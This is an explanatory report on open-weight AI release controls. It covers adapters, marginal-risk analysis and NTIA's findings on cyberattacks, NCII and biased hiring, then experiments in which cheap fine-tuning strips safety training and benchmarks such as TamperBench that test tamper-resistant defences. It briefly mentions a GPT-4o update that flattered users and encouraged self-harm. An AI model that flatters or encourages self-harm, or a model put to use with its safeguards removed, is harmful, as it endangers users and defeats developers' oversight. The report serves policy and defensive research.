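# Adapting open-weight AI models for cyberattacks, non-consensual sexual imagery and discriminatory hiring: the evidence behind release controls

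## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Many people call open-weight models "open source", though most of their developers publish neither the training data nor the training code, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most advanced open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months, so open-weight models will probably be able to do what closed models do today fairly soon.

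People who want controls on the release of open-weight models cite three harmful uses, among other dangers. Attackers can use a model to find flaws in software and to write exploits, code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not permit. Someone can make sexual images or video of a real person without that person's consent, known as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). And an employer can screen job applicants with a model that favours one group over another. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists cyberattacks and NCII among the commonly described misuses of open models. Biased hiring differs because the employer need not intend any harm. It is closer to what *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes as the propagation of flaws, in which a bias in one popular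 model passes into the many products that companies build on it.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has 116.8 billion weights, which take up 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) of storage. It can run on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Denain and Wu (2026) assume for a closely related chip in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the training run would have cost about $3 million to $6 million.

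That figure leaves out most of a developer's spending, which also covers trial runs, generating training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs for released models. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported spending $141 million and $216 million on such computing over roughly a year. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the product of this spending without paying for any of it.

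Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write up medical notes in its house style. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original training because the model already has general language or image skills, and the new examples only have to change its behaviour in a narrower way.

The shift is so small, in fact, that nobody needs to rewrite all the weights to make it. Hu and colleagues built on this in *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the best-known kind of adapter, a small file of added weights that changes a larger model's behaviour. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. Call one such grid W. The method freezes W and trains two thin grids, A and B, whose product has the same dimensions as W, so that the model then runs on

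W′ = W + AB.

A weight matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. Two matrices, A (4,000 by 10) and B (10 by 4,000), hold 80,000 in total. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of weights being trained by a factor of up to 10,000. Memory use fell only threefold because the machine still has to hold the frozen original weights.

An adapter file typically runs to tens of megabytes, and a user can swap one for another without reloading the underlying model, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*. People can therefore share adapters about as easily as photographs. *S-LoRA* (2023) reports that by 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of them for language models and image generators. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters matched full fine-tuning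 on small and medium sets of examples but fell behind when the examples held more information than the adapter could store. Adapters therefore work well for changing a model's manner or teaching it a narrow task, but poorly for teaching it a large body of new material.

The largest models are expensive to run, so people who can download the weights may still be unable to use them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting the servers. Renting chips lowers the upfront cost, and small models can run on a personal computer.

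### Which safeguards survive

The developer of a closed model can layer several safeguards. Some are part of the weights, so any copy of the weights includes them. The others work only when users access the model through the developer.

| Safeguard | What it does | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Keeps harmful material out, so that the model never learns it | Stays in force unless someone supplies the missing material |
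| Safety training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests | Stays at first, but further training can remove it |
| Input and output filters | Check requests and answers with separate software | Work only if the person running the model keeps them on |
| Monitoring | Lets the developer look for patterns of abuse | Ends, as far as the developer is concerned |
| Account bans | Shut out people who break the rules | End |
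| Withdrawal or repair | Takes a faulty model out of service or replaces it | Stops new downloads from the developer and leaves old copies alone |

Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, call filtered training data one of the most durable defences available, so their claim that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release is slightly too strong. Filtering suits some harms better than others. An image generator trained without nudity is less useful for making NCII. Filtering is harder for cyberattacks because knowledge of how to attack a system overlaps with knowledge of how to defend it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list this as an open question in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

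Most released models rely on safety training as their safeguard, and researchers have repeatedly shown that modest further training undoes it. At least one developer plans for this. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published alongside the company's own open-weight models, says that refusals cannot count as a durable safeguard.

External filters are even easier to remove, because the user can simply not run them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, they still have some value because they guard against accidents, stop unsophisticated users and give honest companies something to build into their products. Some monitoring also remains possible, though not of models on private computers. Many people run open-weight models on a rented service, and Kapoor and colleagues note that a company offering such a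 service knows which models its customers use and could cooperate with the developer.

Closed models can be misused too. Users find prompts that get forbidden answers, and Tse and colleagues add that customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell. But unlike the developer of a downloaded model, a closed developer who notices the misuse can intervene.

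### Tampering, and use without it

People debating open-weight models often conflate three activities that require very different amounts of resources: training away a model's refusals, teaching it a harmful skill it lacked, and using it unmodified. The first two are tampering, which means changing downloaded weights to weaken safeguards or add a harmful ability.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, distinguishes removing a model's refusals from adding new abilities. Removing refusals exposes whatever the model could already do. Adding an ability takes expertise, examples from the relevant field and a lot of computing power. The study assumes an adversary who can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on this but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. An experiment that removes refusals is therefore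 weak evidence that the resulting model can break into computer systems, because it may comply with requests that it lacks the ability to carry out.

Both changes can also happen by accident. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for legitimate security work may also make it better at attacks, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

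People can often misuse an open-weight model without modifying it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran recent open-weight models through simulated cyberattacks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that safeguards barely interfered. An employer who uses a downloaded model to rank job applicants probably has no refusals to remove either, because the request is ordinary office work.

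When tampering with a model takes skill, only the first person to do it needs that skill. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four tiers, from ordinary users who never touch the weights to organisations with resources similar to a developer's. A professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and share the modified version, which ordinary users can then download and run. The difficulty of tampering therefore predicts who will do it first, but a much larger group can use the result.

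### Why a release cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. A few months later it released gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when they wrote, from Hugging Face, the main hosting platform for open-weight models. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have replaced the copies they had already downloaded.

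The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removing a model from hosting platforms a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though determined ones can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can also pass weights directly between their own computers. Developers lose control over repairs as well, because a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it, whereas a fix to a closed model reaches every user at once.

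A developer can later release a model that it withheld unnecessarily, but it can't recall a dangerous model after publishing the weights. This is why so much of the debate concerns testing before release.

### What openness gives in return

The properties of open-weight models that defeat safeguards also make the models useful. Developers cannot see what users do with a downloaded model, so a hospital or bank can run it on patient or client records without sending them to an outside company. Developers also cannot withdraw the model, so users can keep a version that no supplier can alter or retire. The UK AI Security Institute lists both advantages, and its own researchers need access to weights for part of their safety work.

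Lower cost is a less certain benefit. The user pays only for computing, which can be cheaper than a closed service over time, especially with a small model that does one job. With a very large model that is used only occasionally, the hardware may cost more than a closed service would.

Researchers gain the most distinctive benefit, since some studies require looking inside the model or altering it. They can also repeat an experiment years later on the same weights. Kapoor and colleagues criticise closed developers for making this difficult by regularly retiring models. Smaller developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and a wider range of people can help decide what model behaviour is acceptable. But Kapoor and colleagues observe that anyone tracing how a bias got into a model needs the training data as well as the weights, and developers seldom publish that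 data.

### Between closed and open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have mostly refined them. At the most closed level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, the public can use it through a website or app, and then other companies' software can call it through a programming interface. Some developers also offer fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers adapt a model while its weights stay on the developer's machines. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, argues that it captures most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still monitor usage and revoke access. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right that the provider keeps that control.

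Developers can limit who downloads a model's weights. Under gated download, the developer gives the weights only to people it has approved, such as academic researchers. Unrestricted download is open to anyone. A licence may forbid certain uses, but a malicious user can ignore it. In the most open releases, the developer also publishes the training data and code.

Staged release moves a model along this range over time. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible misuse between releases. Z.ai did something similar in 2026, when selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 before the company published its weights. The delay gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to stop the release.

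Restricting access to a model works only while the weights stay where the developer put them. Approved users can pass the files on, and Kapoor and colleagues cite the March 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model to show how hard it is to control who downloads a model. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

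## The argument over how much risk a release adds

A list of harms a model could cause is not enough to judge its release in advance, because people broke into computers, faked sexual images and unfairly rejected job applicants long before open-weight models existed. Most of the debate is therefore about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. Attempts to measure it are often called "uplift studies", according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

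### Six steps from a threat to a finding

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method in February 2024, which they adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats to computer systems. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. A lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
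3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, such as something people can now do that older tools did not allow, or that gets past the existing defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

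A model that writes persuasive scam emails adds little risk if email filters catch such messages whether a person or a model wrote them. An analyst who skips the third step would miss this and report the model's fluency as a danger.

The fourth step needs a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues mostly compare a release with the world as it stands, but they also allow comparison with a more restricted release, such as offering the same model only as a hosted service. In that case the analyst must check how well the hosted service's safeguards work.

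The method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, and it covers only intentional misuse, which leaves out most biased hiring.

### What the 2024 survey concluded

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse: personalised scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, NCII and child sexual abuse material. They scored each study against the six steps. Only the study on child sexual abuse material was complete.

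The cyberattack study described the creation of malicious software in very broad terms. It did not specify the attackers or compare open-weight models with closed ones or with information already online. The study of non-consensual sexual imagery had better evidence. It found tens of millions of visitors to sites offering such images and traced the growth to open-weight models, but it did not compare them with photo-editing software or closed models. Either study may still be right, but without these comparisons, neither can show on its own that openness added to the harm.

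Kapoor and colleagues then made their own preliminary assessments of two of the threats. For cyberattacks, they looked only at the automated search for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated tools for this, and the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at it with an open-weight model. When the researchers showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to Meta's open-weight Llama 2, both spotted the flaw. Monitoring by a closed model's developer would also be of limited help, because criminals looking for flaws and engineers trying to fix them ask much the same questions.

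Defenders can search for flaws too, and they have better access to their own systems. But the assessment assumed that defenders would keep their lead in tools and use them, and that better models would not shift the balance sharply towards attackers. The judgement of "low" therefore applied to the models of early 2024, and it relied partly on the absence of known cases.

For NCII they found considerable marginal risk. By 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 faked sexual images. Open-weight image generators added to the risk because someone can fine-tune one on pictures of a particular person, and people with no technical skill can use that version once it is available. Closed services can block such requests, but users of downloaded models easily get round the blocks. Victims had already come forward in several incidents.

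Kapoor and colleagues saw no practical way to stop the spread of general image generators that run on a laptop or phone. They thought it was feasible and warranted to act against models tailored to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and against distribution of the images.

### Why NTIA advised monitoring

The US government adopted the same approach. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, gathered 332 public comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024.

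NTIA used a stricter definition of marginal risk. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies and from AI models too small for the report's scope, such as those with fewer than 10 billion weights. Future releases also had to add to what already-released models made possible. This last condition mattered mainly for proposals to restrict weights, since a restriction does little about models already in circulation.

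On cyberattacks, NTIA called the marginal risk unclear and said it probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. Attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open-weight models might simply continue that trend. Hackers whose methods already worked might not change them. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of deceiving people, and it expected defenders to benefit from the models too.

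NTIA was much firmer about non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It concluded that open-weight models had increased the marginal risk because they let people produce realistic images quickly and in huge numbers, without the editing skill this once took. But the models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million weights, and NTIA knew of no open-weight image generator with more than 10 billion. Its clearest finding of harm therefore concerned models outside its own scope, which would fail its second condition if applied strictly. NTIA pointed out that restrictions on large models might miss this problem.

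NTIA reached no conclusion on discrimination and asked for more research. Companies can fine-tune away a developer's measures against bias, or use a model in decisions about people's rights with little oversight. But federal civil rights law applies to companies whichever kind of model they use, and open weights let many more researchers test for bias.

NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. A ban would also have reduced safety research, limited the evidence NTIA wanted, and pushed investment abroad. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and keep the power to restrict weights if the marginal risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits.

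Closed models were to serve as an early warning of what open-weight models might later be able to do. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open-weight models matching it, when officials could study the ability and decide what to do.

NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. Most research examines models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. The government also did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks. Waiting for evidence puts the burden of proof on those who want controls, and if they turn out to be right, nobody can undo the releases that have already happened.

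### Small steps that add up

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline, which can change over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Each new model can look safe when compared with a post-AI baseline, even as the total risk keeps growing.

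An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a country suffers 1,000 serious cyberattacks a year, and a regulator approves any release that would raise the current number by less than 5%. Every new release raises it by 4%, so every release passes. After ten releases the number is

1,000 × 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1,480,

and after twenty it is about 2,190. The regulator has let attacks more than double without ever approving anything that looked serious. Had it measured every release against the original 1,000, it would have passed the first, at 1,040, and refused the second, at about 1,082.

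Several developers use a moving baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with AI safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system with weaker safeguards, provided that it publicly discloses the change and stays more protective than the rival.

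Meta's wording goes further, because a model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, since the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues warn that, besides the slow build-up, such comparisons could start a race to the bottom in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

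*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds a moral objection. It accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but argues that few people would accept it from someone putting everybody's life at risk. It also argues that treating such comparisons as normal undermines the cooperation that could keep total risk down.

The main reply is that defences also improve. The *International AI Safety Report*, which set out the objection in 2025, also said that better security and a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models advance. In the example, if better defences cut attacks by 4% after each release, the country would suffer about 984 attacks a year after ten releases, slightly fewer than at the start. So the total need not grow, but that depends on someone building the defences, which a regulator can't assume will happen. The reply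 is more convincing for software, where defenders can find and fix flaws, than for NCII, where Kapoor and colleagues doubted that anything could stop the misuse of image generators already released.

Analysts can still use the idea of marginal risk, because the six steps don't require them to take last month's model as the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend warrants a different release threshold.

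### When an equal model is already available

A fixed baseline has the opposite problem. Refusing the second release in the example keeps attacks at 1,040 only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model. If a rival publishes one the same month, attackers can use that, and the refusal has disadvantaged legitimate users while preventing very little. NTIA made this argument about countries, saying that if other countries able to build such models publish the weights, the risks persist whatever the United States does.

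Both objections apply to OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this standard as a moving target, tied to OpenAI's internal framework and without external oversight. But the same article reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, much the same abilities would still have been available, in models that had undergone less testing.

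Still, equal ability doesn't make two models interchangeable. Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold before a company can match a rival's weaker safeguards without adding to misuse, and these apply to releases as well. Attackers must know that the other model can help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more damage together than either can alone.

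The risk a release adds also depends on whether the equally capable model already available is open or closed. NTIA cites OpenAI's account of stopping state-linked hackers who had been using ChatGPT. They had chosen a closed model even though open-weight ones existed, which suggests that closing a model doesn't keep attackers away. But OpenAI could disrupt them partly because the model ran on its own service. The case for blocking a release is therefore weakest when an equally capable model can already be downloaded, and strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability.

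Tse and colleagues would similarly require the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the leading closed models, and lighter measures for those well behind. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes holding open models back as a precaution, but it also accepts that the risks of models behind the frontier are better understood than the risks of those at it.

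Even where the substitution argument holds, it may not excuse the developer. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could correctly say that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would hold all five operators liable anyway. NTIA also denies that it is wise to distribute an unsafe system because others already exist.

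### What would count as evidence for each use

A release can add risk by giving people an ability they lacked, by making an existing harm easier to cause, or by removing someone who could have intervened. The evidence needed to show added risk differs between cyberattacks, non-consensual sexual imagery and discriminatory hiring.

| Use | Capability gain | Fall in cost | Loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
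| Cyberattacks | Attackers succeed where older tools and closed models would have left them stuck | The same attack takes less skill, time or money | Attackers continue after a closed developer would have banned them |
| NCII | People make convincing images that earlier tools could not produce | People without editing skills can make them quickly | Users make images that a hosted service would have blocked |
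| Biased hiring | Hardly relevant, since employers could always reject people unfairly | More employers automate screening, so a biased model affects more applicants | A bias that a hosted model's developer would have corrected stays in use |

A test of how much a release adds to the risk of cyberattacks has to compare attackers using the open-weight model with similar attackers using what they already had. Showing that the model can find a flaw is not enough. The test should also use a tampered version of the model, because Tse and colleagues argue that the relevant ability is whatever a well-resourced user could extract by fine-tuning.

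Releasing a model's weights adds to the risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), even though skilled editors could already fake photographs. It reduces the skill and time required and lets users avoid the blocks on hosted services.

The comparison is hardest to make for biased hiring. Researchers would have to put the same applications through an open-weight model, a closed one and whatever the employer used before. If all of them favour the same group equally, the harm is real but gives no reason to control the release of weights. Release would add harm only if the open-weight model were more biased in practice, reached more applicants or went uncorrected for longer. Researchers would also have to account for the biases that outsiders find and fix because they have the weights. The substitution argument is also weaker here, since Williams and colleagues expect harms from ordinary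 use to grow with the number of people exposed.

### What has overtaken the 2024 judgements

The low rating for cyberattacks is out of date, because an absence of known cases can no longer support it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reports of criminals and other malicious actors using AI in cyberattacks have become more frequent and more detailed than a year earlier, and the UK AI Security Institute has since tested open-weight models in simulated attacks. The reports of misuse cover AI systems in general, so they do not by themselves show how much open weights added to the risk.

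The estimated time for open-weight models to match closed ones has also shortened, from "months or years" in NTIA's 2024 report to less than a year in the 2026 report. NTIA's size limit was already becoming a less reliable guide to capability at publication, when the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several tests. When NTIA wrote, many American open-weight models were ahead of most closed models built elsewhere. Chinese developers have since become major suppliers of open-weight models, so a restriction that bound only American companies would now achieve less.

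The NCII judgement has held up better, because it relied on harm that had already happened and on small models that people still have. The quality of the comparisons has barely improved. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

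## Experiments on removing safety training and making it last

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples each. Afterwards both models complied with most of the harmful requests the researchers tried. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20. In January 2024, Henderson, Qi and colleagues presented the result to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*.

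The models now agreed to requests that the ten examples had not covered, such as writing malware. Henderson and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning had only removed a general barrier and had not added new bad behaviour. Examples with no overtly harmful content could do the same, so a company can't rely on screening its customers' training data to catch the problem. Popular, harmless training sets also weakened the safeguards, though less. Someone adapting a model for a school app could weaken its safeguards without noticing, and Henderson and colleagues wanted developers to warn customers about this.

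The twenty cents was spent on tampering with a closed model, so the figure isn't evidence about open weights in particular. Henderson and colleagues thought that closed models with a fine-tuning service carried about the same risk as open ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) disagrees, arguing that removing safety training is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. The prices don't support the claim about cost. The same paper cites an early study in which undoing the safety training of the largest Llama 2 model cost just under $200, although that model and the closed one differ too much for a fair comparison. Irreversibility is the better argument, because OpenAI can change its service or close an account.

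These models are now very old, but the safeguards on newer ones have not proved much harder to remove. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues reported in April 2026 that about $500 of fine-tuning had removed the safeguards from Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model. The model seemed to keep nearly all of its abilities. That cost is higher than the twenty cents cited earlier, but tiny compared with the millions of dollars a developer spends on a final training run.

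### Why so little training undoes so much

The usual explanation is that safety training suppresses behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. A model learns language, facts and programming from an enormous amount of text, while safety training comes afterwards and uses far less.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) gave the best-known version of this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used artificial tasks, which let them inspect what fine-tuning had changed inside the model. Fine-tuning rarely altered the original abilities. The model usually learned a small addition, which they called a "wrapper", that made an ability seem to have gone. Further fine-tuning on a task that needed the hidden ability restored it within a few updates to the weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey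 of research on the internal workings of models, use the same account to explain why safety training is fragile.

Other research has examined where safety training takes effect. Refusals tend to open with a stock phrase, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) finds that safety training mostly changes how likely the model is to begin that way. It has much less effect on later tokens (words or parts of words). *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reviews work that traces refusals to a very small share of the model's internal components. A change that small is easy to disturb by accident.

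*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also cites a theoretical reason: a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards what it learned from its original training data, because the later set of examples is much smaller. On this view, harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training without containing anything that contradicts it, as long as it moves the weights enough.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model refuses less after harmless fine-tuning, yet a simple classifier applied to its internal activations can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. So the model still represents the difference, but the link between that representation and refusal has weakened.

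Jain and colleagues used artificial tasks, and safety training on a commercial model is messier, so their account is easy to overstate. But it does explain why ten examples could be enough.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Developers could try to make safety training harder to remove. One approach is to simulate harmful fine-tuning during training, measure how much the model's behaviour worsens, and adjust the weights so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, described it as the first to hold up under the paper's own demanding tests, and concluded that progress on the problem was tractable. Another approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal signals that harmful material produces so that the model can't use them coherently.

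Defences have generally done worse when tested by people other than their inventors. Casper and colleagues found that research on defences often reports resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but that in outside tests the best methods held for only several hundred steps. A step is one update to the weights and usually draws on several examples, so the two figures are closer than they look, though a few hundred steps is still very little. They also point out that each method trains against a narrow class of attacks, so an attacker can use a different one, and that the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

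It was hard to say more than this while every team used its own attacks and its own measures of success.

### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight language models. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which have had only the original training on text, and others had been trained further to act as assistants. Five were versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences.

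Each model faced nine kinds of tampering. Two used harmless fine-tuning, to imitate a developer who weakens safeguards by accident, and six used harmful fine-tuning. The ninth left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal signals while it ran. Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts at each combination of model and attack, varying the settings, for a total of about 7,500. A real adversary can also keep trying, so surviving one badly chosen attempt is weak evidence that a defence works.

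They measured harm with an automated grader that scores each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a compliant answer scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. An attempt counted only if the model's MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than 10%, so a model that started at 45% had to stay above roughly 40%.

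The second measure matters because tampering can badly damage a model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful replies without regard to usefulness, one version of Qwen3-8B saw its score on the knowledge test fall from 59% to 18%. That version agreed to every request but would probably have been of little help.

Even with the limit on lost usefulness, every model scored above 0.74 on the harm scale under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar effects, with average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. One Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so a user who wanted a compliant model had little need to modify it.

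Larger size did not protect models. In a smaller trial with one or two attacks, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93.

Comparing base models with assistants partly tests the suppression account. If safety training is only a removable layer, a tampered assistant should behave much like a tampered base model, which never had that layer. The Llama models fit this well. After tampering, both kinds refused about equally often, and the assistants scored higher only because they wrote better answers. In the Qwen3 family, however, the assistants usually ended up less harmful than the base models (0.76 against 0.84 on average for the 4-billion-weight pair), partly because they still refused more. Some effect of Qwen's later training seems to have survived the tampering, but its developer, Alibaba, has not published enough about that training to identify the cause.

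#### How the defences did

Most of the five ready-made defences made little difference. TAR did best, cutting the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the knowledge test before any tampering, against about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. A second automated grader scored TAR more favourably, giving it an average of 0.41 under harmful attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The size of the benefit therefore depends a good deal on the grader, although few people would choose to use a model that had lost so much accuracy.

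Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two nearly destroyed the Llama models' performance on the knowledge test and still left average harm scores of at least 0.70. Four others barely changed the scores of the two assistant models. TAR lowered the average for one model from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower it for the other two.

Careful tuning of a defence called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, which used a short training run and only a small share of harmful examples. Against the full-strength attack, every version of the defences in this trial still let the score reach at least 0.82. Defences like these might therefore help a company that weakens its model by accident, or a fine-tuning service that lets a few bad examples through, but they offer little protection against someone who has the weights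 and intends to remove the safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues conclude that existing models and defences "do not provide durable protection against tampering". In the University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Hossain says that today's defences don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee a released model's safety if someone chooses to modify it. His colleague Sirisha Rambhatla adds that open-weight models remain essential to research and accountability, and that the weaknesses may not be unique to them.

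The 21 models are small, and five are variants of a single model, so the announcement's description of them as "leading" is generous. More important for the debate over release, the harm score rewards answers for being specific and convincing, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work. A confident explanation of a procedure can therefore score well even if it is wrong.

### Leaving dangerous material out

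If a finished model's abilities are hard to remove, a developer might do better to prevent the model from acquiring them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had filtered out documents related to dangerous biology.

The filter first picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms. A small AI classifier then checked whether their subject was worrying. The strictest version used only the list and removed about 8% of the documents, many of them harmless. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

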